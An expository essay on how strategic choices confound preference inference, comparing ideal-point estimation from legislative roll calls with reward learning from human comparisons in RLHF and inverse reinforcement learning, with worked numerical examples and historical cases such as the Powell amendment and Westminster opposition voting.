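# Strategic behaviour as a hidden confound in learning preferences from human actions

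## How preferences are inferred from choices, and how strategy misleads the inference

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists estimate how much buyers care about a car's price from the cars they buy and sell. Political scientists estimate how far left or right legislators stand from their votes. Developers of AI systems estimate which answers people like from their choices between pairs of answers. In each case the researcher sees only the choices, and so needs a choice model, a rule that gives the probability of each action for given preferences. The researcher then looks for the preferences that make the recorded actions most probable.

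Most of the rules commonly used to infer preferences from choices assume that the choices are sincere, meaning that a person picks the option whose own content she prefers, apart from random errors. But people also choose strategically, to bring about a later effect on an outcome, a party, an audience or whoever is drawing the inference. A senator may vote against a bill she likes in order to embarrass the leaders who wrote it, and a rule that assumes sincerity would mistake her tactic for a dislike of the bill. Scholars of legislatures have faced this problem for decades, and the arithmetic is simplest in their case.

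### The spatial model of voting

The data are roll-call votes, in which the clerk records each member's choice by name. Statistical work on such votes in the US Congress goes back at least to a 1958 study by Duncan MacRae, according to *Ideal Point Estimation* (Carroll, 2023). Current methods use a spatial model, in which policies lie on a line from left to right. Each legislator has a most preferred position on the line, called the ideal point and written x. In the model, a vote offers two positions, one for yea and one for nay, and the legislator votes for the one nearer to x.

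Nobody votes quite so tidily, so the researcher adds a random shock. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, start from a legislator whose satisfaction with a policy falls with the square of its distance from x. If the yea position is ζ and the nay position is ψ, she compares −(x − ζ)² plus a shock with −(x − ψ)² plus another shock. Subtract one from the other and the x² terms cancel, which leaves

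2(ζ − ψ)(x − (ζ + ψ)/2) + the difference between the shocks.

She votes yea when this is positive. Only two features of the vote matter: the midpoint between the positions, and the gap between them relative to the size of the shocks. Call the midpoint α and the scaled gap β. With shocks of a convenient shape, the result is the formula that Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, use:

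P(yea) = Λ(β(x − α)), where Λ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function Λ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. (Clinton, Jackman and Rivers write βx − α instead, so that their cutpoint is α/β, and they use normally distributed shocks, which put a slightly different S-shaped curve in place of Λ.)

The midpoint α is the cutpoint, the position at which a voter is indifferent between yea and nay and so votes yea half the time. The slope β is positive when yea is the right-hand option and negative when it is the left-hand one. The larger its absolute value, the more cleanly the vote divides the chamber. A member one unit from the cutpoint, on the yea side, has a 73% probability of voting yea when the slope is 1 and a 98% probability when it is 4.

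The researcher observes none of these quantities, only a table with a row for each member, a column for each vote, and a yea or nay in each cell. To fit the model, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded votes and searches for the values of x, α and β that make the product large. The 105th Senate, with 100 members and 534 non-unanimous votes, has 1,168 unknowns, one for each senator and two for each vote. The search is feasible because a computer can alternate between estimating the ideal points with the cutpoints and slopes held fixed and estimating the cutpoints and slopes with the ideal points held fixed. Each step is close to an ordinary regression.

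NOMINATE, the method that Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal introduced in 1985, alternates in this way to find the best-fitting values. Clinton and colleagues instead use simulation to draw many sets of values in proportion to how plausible the votes make them, which also gives error bars and makes it easier to add things like party effects. On the basic model, the two methods give nearly the same results. For the 106th House of Representatives, their ideal points correlated at .996, and a single left-right line correctly classified 89.9% of 444,326 individual votes. This agreement isn't evidence that the votes were sincere, because both methods assume they were.

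The scale is arbitrary because shifting every ideal point and every policy by the same amount changes no votes. Researchers therefore fix it by convention, for example by setting the members' average to 0 and their standard deviation to 1. The model also needs voting errors to estimate how far apart members are. Clinton (2012), in *Using Roll Call Estimates to Test Models of Politics*, points out that if everyone voted without error, the votes would reveal only the order of the members and not the distances between them. The model infers those distances from how often members stray, so a left-wing member who breaks with the left on two votes in a hundred is placed further left than one who does so on seven. The estimated distances therefore depend most on stray votes, which look just like strategic ones.

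### The same rule in machine learning

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward function to people's comparisons of a model's outputs, then train the model on it. A reward function describes numerically how much a person values each outcome. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers written by people. They then show labellers, the people whose judgements train the model, two answers to the same prompt and record which one each labeller prefers. In one of their examples, the question was whether the model knew who the South African president was. The participant preferred an answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source over the answer "Jacob Zuma". From many such pairs, the developers fit a reward model, which assigns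 every answer a score. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that score well, without changing it too much.

The choice model in the middle of this process is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(first answer preferred to second) = Λ(r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. The logistic curve gets there by the same route as before. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each labeller a hidden utility for each answer and adds independent noise from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed cousin of the bell curve. The difference between two such noise terms follows a logistic distribution, and the formula drops out. With bell-curve noise one gets Thurstone's model instead, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes, just as normal shocks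 alter the curve for legislators. Here too the zero point is arbitrary: Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can pin down only differences in reward.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes observed behaviour, rather than explicit judgements, and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, searching for behaviour that earns a high reward under a given reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) identifies what may be the largest published application of IRL, which used 110 million trips from Google Maps to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

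The usual choice model in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, choice. The probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to e^(βr), where r is the option's reward and β measures how reliably she picks the best one. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that this rule can describe many kinds of human feedback. In a comparison, the person chooses between two paths that a robot might take. In a demonstration, she chooses among all the paths she could have shown it. When she switches the robot off, she chooses its standing still over what it was about to do. The rule remains standard. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for example, applies it to demonstrations,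 comparisons and emergency stops.

With only two options, noisily rational choice reduces to Λ(β(r₁ − r₂)), which is the Bradley-Terry model with a parameter β for how reliable the choices are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the Boltzmann, multinomial logit and Bradley-Terry models as one model under several names. The legislator's voting formula is the same two-option rule, with the reward of a policy equal to minus its squared distance from her ideal point. A roll-call vote is therefore a Bradley-Terry comparison between two policies. In all these settings, the researcher explains an action by a sincere preference plus a random error, and the model has no term for any other motive.

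Unlike the other two, IRL models a person who acts over time and looks ahead. As Rawat and Rust explain, the number in the exponent is then the reward now plus the expected reward later. IRL can therefore account for a driver who takes a dull road because it leads to a fast one. The inference goes wrong when choices depend on consequences that the researcher has left out of the model, such as a party leader's reaction or what an observing machine will infer.

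### Four aims of a strategic choice

Some strategic votes are based on where the legislator expects the vote to lead rather than on the text itself. Majority leaders in the US Senate sometimes vote with the minority so that they can offer a further motion if their own side loses, and Clinton cites a 2007 study by Roberts which found that this affects how extreme the leaders appear. Clinton observes that if every member looked ahead in the same way, the estimates would describe preferences over expected outcomes instead of over the proposals. The estimates go wrong when some members look ahead and others vote on the text.

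Members may also vote to gain party rewards. Leaders can make a member's life easier or harder, so she may vote with them on a bill even when the alternative is closer to her own view. Interest groups that buy votes, or try to, have the same effect.

Legislators can also use a vote to send a message to an audience. Clinton mentions a study by Hug in which members of the Swiss lower house voted differently when they believed their votes were confidential than when they knew they were public. Fowler and Lewis count a nay vote as a protest when a member of the majority party prefers the measure to the status quo and at least 90% of her party supports it. They suggest that such members, including some well-known left-wing House Democrats, want to show displeasure with their party's agenda or leaders. Because the bill passes anyway, these members give up little by voting against it.

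Finally, people may choose in order to influence the learner, the statistical method or AI system that infers their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes labellers who have one reward function but answer as if they had another, because their answers shape the model that everyone will get. Suppose a labeller likes fairly short answers and suspects that most other labellers like long ones. Because her answers are pooled with theirs, she can move the compromise towards what she wants by always picking the shorter answer, even when it is too curt for her own taste. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, notes that reward models which merge comparisons from people with different preferences can create such incentives. The aim need not be selfish. Someone who exaggerates a movement so that a robot will understand it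 is also choosing for the effect on the learner.

That last case has no close parallel in roll-call voting. A labeller may gain a good deal when a reward model changes, whereas a senator gains nothing when a political scientist's estimate of her preferences changes. This difference is the main reason to doubt that experience with legislatures applies to AI without adjustment.

### Why strategy is a confound and not noise

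All these models contain an error term, but it cannot properly account for strategic choices. In the standard voting models, as Clinton describes them, each legislator receives an independent shock on every vote, drawn from the same distribution as everyone else's. Strategic departures, however, depend on who the legislator is. Leaders have procedural reasons to switch sides that backbenchers lack, and a protest vote makes sense for a member whose party will win without her. When party leaders pressure their members, they push many of them in the same direction at once, so the departures do not cancel out.

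Clinton puts the consequence in one line. If pressure affects votes, the estimate is not x but

x* = x + p,

where p is the effect of the pressure, and the same equation serves for any other strategic motive. He expects p to vary with x and from vote to vote. An off-the-shelf estimate then mixes pressured and unpressured behaviour, and the votes alone do not show how much of each went in (whether other evidence can separate x from p is a harder question). The sign of p depends on the motive. Pressure from leaders pushes the members of each party towards their own side, and Clinton and colleagues warn that a model without a term for it will show more polarisation than the true preferences contain. Protest by a party's most extreme members has the opposite effect and makes them look moderate.

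A confounder is a variable that affects both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, and so distorts the link between them. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives an example from RLHF in which everyone is sincere. Medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. Other users ask different questions and like different answers. If the developers do not know which users are experts, they cannot tell whether jargon appeals to users in general or only to the people who saw it. In a legislature, a member's role can be a confounder too, because it is correlated with her views and also affects her votes directly.

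In 2001, Senator James Jeffords left the Republican party, which gave the Democrats control of the US Senate and made Tom Daschle majority leader instead of minority leader. This was close to an experiment, and Clinton and colleagues estimated senators' ideal points from the votes before and after the switch. Daschle moved from roughly the 10th most liberal senator to roughly the 41st, most likely the largest change of rank in the chamber. Jeffords's own change was only the seventh largest. Clinton and colleagues suggest that majority leaders moderate their policy positions, though they are cautious about a result from one Congress. Procedural votes of the kind Roberts studied could produce the same shift. Under either explanation, it is hard to believe that Daschle's convictions changed that much because a colleague left the other party.

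The same mistake occurs in machine learning when the motives are not strategic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of a smoker who wants to quit but smokes every day. A model that treats her lapses as random error may predict her next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what she values. In one of the paper's simulations, a person ate at a doughnut shop in two of three episodes. A standard model inferred that the person preferred doughnuts, while a model that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the vegetarian café.

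One possible repair is to let the learner fit the reliability setting β instead of fixing it in advance. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that this approximates many known biases and gives better estimates of the reward. It helps less with strategic choices. A model with a lower β predicts choices spread more evenly over the options, which suits someone who errs in every direction. A legislator under party discipline errs in only one direction and looks more consistent than a sincere colleague, so the fitted β would go up.

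Suppose 100 votes all have cutpoint 0 and a slope of size 1, and yea is always the left-hand position. Then β = −1 and P(yea) = Λ(−x). A member who votes yea 98 times gets the estimate x for which Λ(−x) = 0.98, which is −ln(98/2) = −3.89. A second member has the same views and would sincerely cast the same 98 yeas, but she votes nay on five of those bills in protest because they do not go far enough left. Her record is 93 yeas to 7 nays, so her estimate is −ln(93/7) = −2.59. Thus p is about +1.3, and the five protest votes have moved her estimate a third of the way to the centre.

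More data of the same kind will not help. With 1,000 votes in the same proportions, 980 to 20 and 930 to 70, the estimates stay the same and only the error bars shrink. With 100 votes, the 95% intervals run from about −5.3 to −2.5 for the sincere member and from −3.4 to −1.8 for the protester. They overlap, so a careful analyst would hesitate to rank the two. With 1,000 votes, the intervals are −4.3 to −3.4 and −2.8 to −2.3, and the same analyst would confidently report that two people with identical views disagree. If the protester's seven stray votes in a hundred had instead been random noise, the rate would drift back towards two in a hundred as the record grew.

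The size of p also depends on where the member stands. If she would sincerely have voted yea 60 times, five protests move her estimate from −0.41 to −0.20, a shift of only 0.2. Near the ends of the scale, the estimate depends on a handful of nays, so each one has a large effect. This sensitivity also lets party pressure shift the estimate in the opposite direction. If the leaders talk the sincere member out of one of her two nays, her record becomes 99 to 1 and her estimate −4.60. If they talk her out of both, no finite estimate fits, and the researcher has to keep it finite with a bound or a prior assumption.

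These calculations keep the cutpoints fixed. In practice, the researcher estimates them from the same table, so a protest by a whole bloc can distort the estimates for the bill as well as for the members.

Because the formula is the same, the numbers carry over to RLHF. If 100 labellers compare two answers, 98 prefer the first, and all report honestly, the fitted gap in reward is ln(98/2) = 3.89. If five of the 98 report the opposite to steer the model, the gap falls to ln(93/7) = 2.59. Recruiting ten times as many labellers with the same share of strategic labellers would not change that gap.

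## The case for reading choices as sincere

Five strategic votes in a hundred can move an estimate a long way, but defenders of the simple model have doubted that legislators cast such votes, or that those who do behave any differently from their colleagues. In *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis*, the working paper behind NOMINATE, Poole and Rosenthal (1983) conceded that the assumption of sincere voting might look like the method's main limitation, but gave two reasons to expect little strategic voting in Congress.

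Legislators have two reasons to vote sincerely. First, votes are public, so a member who values a bill for what it does for her constituents will find it hard to vote against them today for some other gain later. Second, nobody knows the agenda in advance. A strategic vote works only if later votes go as planned, and Poole and Rosenthal, following Morris Fiorina, argue that promises about future votes are very unreliable.

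Publicity is a weaker defence, because it also gives members a reason to use their votes to send messages. Poole and Rosenthal acknowledged that the model's assumption of independent errors is "obviously inappropriate" if there is substantial strategic voting, or if members trade votes across bills (log-rolling).

The model's record counts in its favour. Poole and Rosenthal (1990), in *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, analysed every roll call from 1789 to 1985 and found one main dimension, at times with a weaker second one. Members' estimated positions were very stable in the modern era. If tactics drove most votes, one would expect these estimates to change often, because tactics depend on a constantly changing agenda. Stability is weaker evidence against party pressure, which can push a member the same way for her whole career.

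### If everyone looks ahead

Even if members look ahead, it may not matter as long as they all do, according to an argument that Clinton credits to a 1997 book by Poole and Rosenthal. The argument relies on the sophisticated equivalent of an option, which is the outcome the option will eventually lead to, given how everyone will vote later. A member who looks ahead votes for the option whose sophisticated equivalent is nearer to her ideal point.

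Clinton and Meirowitz (2003), in *Integrating Voting Theory and Roll Call Analysis*, illustrate the idea with an agenda of three votes. If the first motion passes, the chamber goes on to the second, and if the second fails, it goes on to the third. In their example the first passes, the second fails and the third passes. Write y₁ and n₁ for the positions that yea and nay stand for on the first vote, and so on. A standard method treats all six positions as unrelated. But members who foresee the whole sequence know that passing the first motion means defeating the second and passing the third, so for them

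y₁ = n₂ = y₃.

This needn't disturb the ideal points, as an invented example shows. The scale is spending on a new programme, where current spending is 0 and the median member wants 4. Members vote first on whether to take up a bill that would spend 10, and second on whether to pass it as written. If that fails, they vote a third time, on a reduced version that would spend 4. The median member prefers 4 to both 10 and 0, so the second vote fails and the third passes.

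A member who takes the first vote at face value compares 10 with 0, and votes yea if she wants more than 5. A member who looks ahead compares 4 with 0, and votes yea if she wants more than 2. If everyone looks ahead, the vote still splits the chamber at a single point, with those who want to spend more voting yea. The researcher estimates the cutpoint from the votes instead of fixing it at 5, so the estimate comes out at 2. The slope changes too, because the options are 4 apart instead of 10 and random shocks blur the division more. The ideal points stay the same. In this sense every strategic member is voting sincerely, but between outcomes rather than texts.

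One cutpoint can still describe the vote when members are uncertain about what will happen. If a yea could lead to several outcomes, with mean μ and variance σ², and satisfaction falls with squared distance, a member at x expects satisfaction of −(x − μ)² − σ² from voting yea. The expression for nay has the same form, so the x² terms still cancel when one is subtracted from the other. If members think the full bill has a one in four chance of passing on the second vote, and that the reduced version will otherwise pass, the cutpoint on the first vote is about 3.4. Members must agree on the odds, though, because those with different expectations would have different cutpoints.

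The estimates for bills are less reliable than those for members. Researchers sometimes put two legislatures on one scale by using a proposal both voted on, but Clinton warns that identically worded proposals may mean different things in different strategic settings. The motion to take up the spending bill would have a cutpoint of 5 in a chamber whose members took it at face value and 2 in a chamber whose members looked ahead. A researcher who treated those cutpoints as the same point would misplace one chamber by 3 units relative to the other.

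Clinton warns that the argument fails when only some members look ahead. In the spending example, a member who wants 3 and looks ahead votes yea, while a colleague who wants 4 and takes the motion at face value votes nay, so the vote puts them in the wrong order. If they vote this way many times, their estimated ideal points may also be in the wrong order.

How often this happens is a separate question, but the condition of uniform strategy is hard to meet when leaders and backbenchers have such different reasons to switch sides. Clinton also cites work by Spirling and McLean on the British parliament, where the contest between government and opposition can create incentives for strategic voting. Those incentives are unlikely to be the same on both sides. The argument also doesn't cover party pressure or protest. A reward for loyalty depends on the vote itself, not the outcome, so replacing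 the options with their equivalents doesn't remove it.

### Two famous cases of strategic voting

A killer amendment is one that makes a bill fail. Opponents of the bill may vote for the amendment even though they dislike it, because they expect the amended bill to lose. A much-studied example is the Powell amendment of 1956, which added a ban on racial discrimination to a bill giving federal aid to schools. The House of Representatives adopted the amendment and then defeated the bill by 224 votes to 194. In 1957 the House narrowly defeated another aid bill that did not include the amendment. In the next Congress, the House adopted a Powell amendment to an aid bill and still passed the bill, by 206 to 189.

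Earlier researchers tried to determine whether members who voted on the amendment in 1956 thought they were voting on whether to kill the bill. They sorted members by interest-group scores or existing ideal points, worked out how each type would vote sincerely and strategically, and counted which pattern was more common. Clinton and Meirowitz objected that such scores already rest on assumptions about how members vote, so they included the agenda in the estimation instead.

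The aid bills produced five relevant votes between 1956 and the 86th Congress, which left ten positions to estimate, each on a left-right dimension and a civil rights dimension. Clinton and Meirowitz reduced that number by assuming, for example, that every defeat of an aid bill led to the same outcome, no federal aid. They then fitted a constrained model, in which passing the amendment in 1956 had the same position as killing the bill, as it would if members had looked ahead and expected the amended bill to fail, and a free model, in which the two positions could differ. Both models allowed Republicans, Southern Democrats and other Democrats to see the options differently. The data were 173,598 individual votes on 452 roll calls, which were also used to estimate 583 ideal points.

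The usual measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to the recorded votes. Values closer to zero are better. The free model scored −201,475.3 and the constrained model −202,752.3, so forcing the two positions together worsened the fit by 1,277. The free model still fit clearly better after a penalty for its extra parameters.

It seems safer to rely on the direction of the gap between those totals than on its size. Giving every vote a probability of one half would score about −120,300, better than either model, so the published totals probably include something besides the probabilities of the recorded votes. They are also the best values among 200 simulated draws, not true maxima.

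The estimated positions also support reading the votes as sincere. For both groups of Democrats, the position for passing the amendment was far from the position for killing the bill. For Republicans, the two positions coincided on civil rights but did not noticeably overlap overall. The Republican estimates came closest to fitting the killer-amendment explanation. Clinton and Meirowitz concluded that the votes give no strong evidence that members expected the amendment to sink the bill.

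This result supports the simple model, because scholars had picked out this case as a likely example of strategic voting, but it isn't decisive. The estimated positions for Democrats were imprecise, and Clinton and Meirowitz suggest that members within those groups may have seen the amendment differently. A test that assumes everyone in a group saw it the same way could easily miss a few members who voted strategically, and it is this mixture of sincere and strategic voters that distorts estimates of ideal points.

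They also describe a test of the Compromise of 1790. In the traditional story, Alexander Hamilton and James Madison agreed at a dinner given by Thomas Jefferson that the federal government would take over the states' war debts and the capital would move to the Potomac. If members of the House knew of the deal, a yea on the capital bill, the funding bill or either of two later amendments about the debts was a yea to the same final package, so all four yea positions should coincide.

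The votes didn't support this. Members seem to have settled the capital and the debts separately, with a compromise on the debts between federal assumption and lower interest payments. As with the Powell amendment, the finding concerns what members in general foresaw, so a private bargain that changed only a few votes might not show up.

### Errors that more data cannot remove

The simple model can go wrong even when every vote is sincere. Clinton and Meirowitz (2001), in *Agenda Constrained Legislator Ideal Points and the Spatial Voting Model*, start from the fact that a nay is usually a vote for the status quo, which depends on what has passed before. Their example is the interest rate on the war debts. Suppose the existing rate is 6%, and Congress votes first on 3% and then on 4%. If 3% passes, the second vote is about raising the rate to 4%. If it fails, the second vote is about lowering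 the rate to 4%. A senator who wants low interest would support lowering the rate to 4% but might well oppose raising it to 4%.

Standard methods leave out this link. They treat each nay position as a free parameter, so shuffling the order of the votes doesn't change their estimates. Clinton and Meirowitz proved that, apart from rare coincidences, these estimates differ from those that account for the agenda, and that the difference doesn't vanish as votes or legislators are added. If the method that accounts for the agenda converges on the true ideal points, the standard method generally converges on something else. The proof assumes sincere voting, so it isn't evidence about strategy, but it gives reason to doubt that a large enough record will make up for what a model omits.

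An error that provably persists may still be small. When Clinton and Meirowitz applied both methods to the first House, of 1789 to 1791, the two sets of ideal points correlated at .971. Some comparisons between individual members still changed a good deal. For example, the standard method clearly separated Sedgwick and Floyd, while the other method barely distinguished them. The estimated cutpoints correlated at only .25, so the choice of method mattered much more for studying the bills than for studying the members.

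Hirsch (2010), in *Theory Driven Bias in Ideal Point Estimates*, found that a related bias hardly matters in practice. Some theories of lawmaking hold that a bill passes only if certain pivotal members all consent, so those members vote the same way on every successful bill. Clinton argued in 2007 that ideal points estimated from those bills would falsely show the pivotal members as indistinguishable. Hirsch simulated such votes with random errors added, which help tell the members apart because their votes no longer match exactly. The bias appeared only in small samples where members made almost no errors, and Hirsch judged it unlikely to be consequential with data from the US Congress.

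Clinton later ran similar simulations, with 51 legislators placed between −1 and 1 and up to 1,000 votes. In one version, an agenda setter made take-it-or-leave-it offers to the median member. Policies that already lay between the two never came to a vote, because any change would make one of them worse off. When voting errors were as large as Hirsch's, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the estimates tracked the true positions closely. When the standard deviation was 0.01, the estimates for members between the setter and the median bunched together because no vote divided those members, but the overall correlation with the true positions was still 0.96.

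That figure is reassuring for ranking a whole chamber, but less so for measuring the distance between two members near the middle, which many theories of gridlock require. The simulations also don't model strategic voting, because the legislators vote sincerely, apart from random error, and the strategy is in choosing what comes to a vote. Hirsch therefore gives a good reason not to assume that every theoretical bias is large, but the result doesn't extend to members whose departures from sincerity are all in the same direction.

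### Which preferences to measure

An estimate that is wrong about a legislator's private views may still accurately measure something else. Clinton distinguishes three sets of ideal points: those that members would reveal without pressure, those that include the effects of pressure, and the off-the-shelf estimates, which mix the two. The word "preference" doesn't determine which set to use, because an ideal point may reflect a member's own convictions, her constituents' wishes or some combination of the two.

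Clinton notes that public positions are usually enough for studies of representation. Voters live under the laws that their representative helps to pass, whatever she thinks of them in private. Public positions can also be enough for prediction. If party leaders will press a member next year as they did this year, an estimate that includes the effect of that pressure should forecast her votes better than perfect knowledge of her private preferences would. The forecast becomes unreliable when her situation changes, as Tom Daschle's did when he became majority leader. Her public record may also be a poor guide to which policy would leave her most satisfied, because that depends on her private preferences.

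Developers who train AI systems on human judgements face the same choice. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that labellers can play. In the extension model, they apply the designers' judgements to cases the designers have no time to decide. In the evidence model, they provide information about facts or about what a community believes or values. In the authority model, they help decide how the system should behave because they represent the people it affects.

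Under the extension model, labellers are supposed to choose as the designers would, rather than sincerely. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They tested candidate labellers for agreement with their own rankings, and used 75% agreement as a soft threshold. A labeller who likes short answers should still choose the long one if the researchers would. If she picks short answers to steer the model, she has done the job badly, and the designers are free to overrule her.

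Her private taste matters much more when developers want evidence about a community's preferences. Coyne argues that they should then recruit a representative group and preserve the share of people on each side instead of reducing it to a majority verdict. Exaggerated answers would distort what they are trying to measure. On a factual question, such as whether a medication dose is correct, the developers need her knowledge rather than her preference, whether sincere or strategic.

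The authority model is the hardest case. Coyne compares the labellers to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give developers a reason to act even when the developers disagree. A legislature counts a tactical vote in full, so one could argue that developers should count a tactical label in full too. But the labellers' authority depends on their representing the public, and a few people who are good at gaming the process could gain more than their share of influence. Whether that is acceptable depends on which decision rules are fair, and better estimates of private preferences wouldn't settle that.

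Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate questions. Designers can reasonably set a chatbot's tone, while a representative panel might decide whether it should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. Existing instructions often leave the labellers' role unclear. InstructGPT's labellers were told to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could have applied company policy, community standards or their own sense of those words. If all the labellers had answered as the designers would, the reward model could have recovered the designers' preferences, much as uniform strategy leaves legislators' ideal points intact. If some answered for the designers and others for themselves, the data contained the kind of mixture Clinton warns about, even if no labeller was trying to manipulate anything.

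## The case for modelling strategy and party pressure

Treating votes in the British House of Commons as sincere can put members in the wrong order. Spirling and McLean (2006), in *UK OC OK?*, examined rankings produced by Optimal Classification, a method Keith Poole published in 2000. The method looks for the order of members and the cutpoints that leave the fewest votes on the wrong side of them, without assuming a particular error distribution. Spirling and McLean found that its rankings of the modern Commons were misleading. They used simulations and qualitative evidence to trace this to the contest between government and opposition and the strategic voting that goes with it.

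Suppose a Labour government proposes a modest welfare bill. The Conservatives vote against it because they are the opposition, and a few left-wing Labour members vote against it because they want something bolder. If this happens often, the rebels' voting records look more like the Conservatives' than like those of loyal Labour members. The method then places some of the most left-wing people in the House to the right of their own party.

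One response is to add a separate term for the strategic motive to the choice model, which requires some idea of what that motive is.

### Why an opposition votes as a bloc

Party whips reward loyal members and punish rebels. Dewan and Spirling (2010), in *Strategic Opposition and Government Cohesion in Westminster Democracies*, point out that whipping explains why a party votes together, but not which way it votes. Opposition leaders could just as well order their members to support every government bill.

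Shared preferences don't explain it well either. The Scottish National Party (SNP) and Labour are both centre-left parties. When both were in opposition at Westminster, from 1992 to 1997, they voted differently about 5% of the time. The figure rose to 41% after Labour took office and to 69% in the following parliament. It was also 69% in the first Scottish Parliament, where Labour governed in coalition and the SNP was the main opposition. Some of the rise may reflect sincere disagreement, because two parties can both reject Conservative bills and still disagree about Labour's.

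A single dimension correctly predicted about 95% of votes in the Scottish Parliament. Labour was at one end, the SNP and the Scottish Socialists were at the other, and the Conservatives were in between. This ordering can't be a left-right scale, and it is hard to read as support for Scottish independence, because the Conservatives are firm unionists. In Congress, a good fit was evidence for the simple model, but here the model fits very well and measures something other than ideology.

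Dewan and Spirling explain the pattern with a model in which the government proposes a bill and the chamber accepts or rejects it. In a chamber of five with invented positions, the government members are at 2, 4 and 10, the opposition members are at 8 and 14, and current policy is at 11. The member at 4 writes the bill, and indifferent members vote for it.

If everyone votes sincerely, the proposer needs one vote besides her own and that of the member at 2. The opposition member at 8 is indifferent between 11 and 5, so the proposer offers 5 and the bill passes. If the opposition instead commits in advance to voting against every bill, the proposer needs her colleague at 10. He will accept nothing below 9, so the proposer offers 9. Both opposition members prefer 9 to 5, so they gain from the commitment.

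The member at 8 therefore votes against a bill that she prefers to current policy. The cutpoint between 9 and 11 is 10, so a researcher who took her nay as sincere would place her to the right of 10, beyond the government member who voted yea. Spirling and McLean described this kind of misranking.

The promise has to come before the bill, because if the proposer offered 6 and the member at 8 were still free to choose, she would take it. Dewan and Spirling treat the whip as the device that removes this freedom. The tactic also works only if current policy lies on the opposition's side of the proposer and some opposition members are closer to the proposer than some government members are. When the parties don't overlap, the government can ignore the opposition's votes. A model that assumes sincere voting will therefore exaggerate the distance between parties on the bills where their preferences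 overlap. Dewan and Spirling expect the opposition to vote as a bloc on some bills and sincerely on others, so the defence that everyone looks ahead in the same way doesn't apply.

### A term for pressure

Clinton and Meirowitz describe the general remedy, which is to add a "bribe" to the voting equation. In the notation used for legislators above,

P(yea) = Λ(β(x − α) + b),

where b is whatever the member gains or loses by voting yea, apart from the policy itself. For a member exactly at the cutpoint, b = 2 raises the probability of a yea from 50% to 88%.

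If b could take any value for each member on each vote, the model could fit any voting record, so its fit would reveal nothing. For the 105th Senate, it would need up to 53,400 bribes, one for each senator on each vote. The researcher therefore has to specify where b is zero or where it is the same for many members. Clinton and Meirowitz suggest naming the members and votes that an interest group might have influenced, setting b to zero everywhere else, and testing whether its average for the named votes differs from zero. They prefer this to the common practice of comparing members' NOMINATE scores with the money they received, because any money that influenced votes would already have changed the scores.

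The main methods for measuring party pressure differ in where they allow b to vary.

### Lopsided votes as a baseline

Party leaders have little reason to spend favours on a vote that they are certain to win or lose. Snyder and Groseclose (2000), in *Estimating party influence in congressional roll-call voting*, built a method on this idea. They first estimate ideal points using only lopsided votes, in which the winning side has more than 65%. Then, for each vote, they fit

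v = c₀ + c₁x + c₂D + error,

where v is 1 for a yea and 0 for a nay, x is the ideal point from the lopsided votes, and D is 1 for a Democrat and 0 for a Republican. The party effect is c₂. If it is 0.2, a Democrat is 20 percentage points more likely to vote yea than a Republican with the same ideal point.

In the working paper *Estimating Party Influence on Congressional Roll-Call Voting*, Snyder and Groseclose (1997) reported strong evidence of party pressure in both chambers in nearly every Congress from 1871 to 1995. In the post-war House, it was especially common on procedural votes, such as motions to cut off debate. It was also frequent on budgets, taxes and social security, rare on moral and religious issues, and absent on gun control. This is roughly what one would expect if leaders apply pressure where the party's programme is at stake and leave members alone on matters of conscience.

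Critics attacked both steps. McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2001) objected in *The Hunt for Party Discipline in Congress* that lopsided votes provide little information about moderates. In a 90-to-10 vote, the 10 come from one end of the chamber and the moderates all vote with the majority. Snyder and Groseclose (2001) replied in *Estimating Party Influence on Roll Call Voting* that voting is random enough for moderates often to join the extremists on such votes. They also pointed out that some motions need a supermajority. An even split on one of these motions counts as lopsided because it is far from passing, but it still divides the moderates.

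Protest voting is a further difficulty. When the result is safe, leaders have no reason to apply pressure, but members can also protest without changing the outcome. Lopsided votes may therefore be free of party pressure but still contain many strategic protest votes, which Fowler and Lewis's protest-vote model addresses.

The objection to the second step seems more damaging. Cox and Poole (2002), in *On Measuring Partisanship in Roll Call Voting*, noted that the equation fits a straight line to probabilities that follow an S-shaped curve. The line is off in one direction for most members on the left and in the other for most on the right. Because party correlates with ideology, the party term absorbs some of this error.

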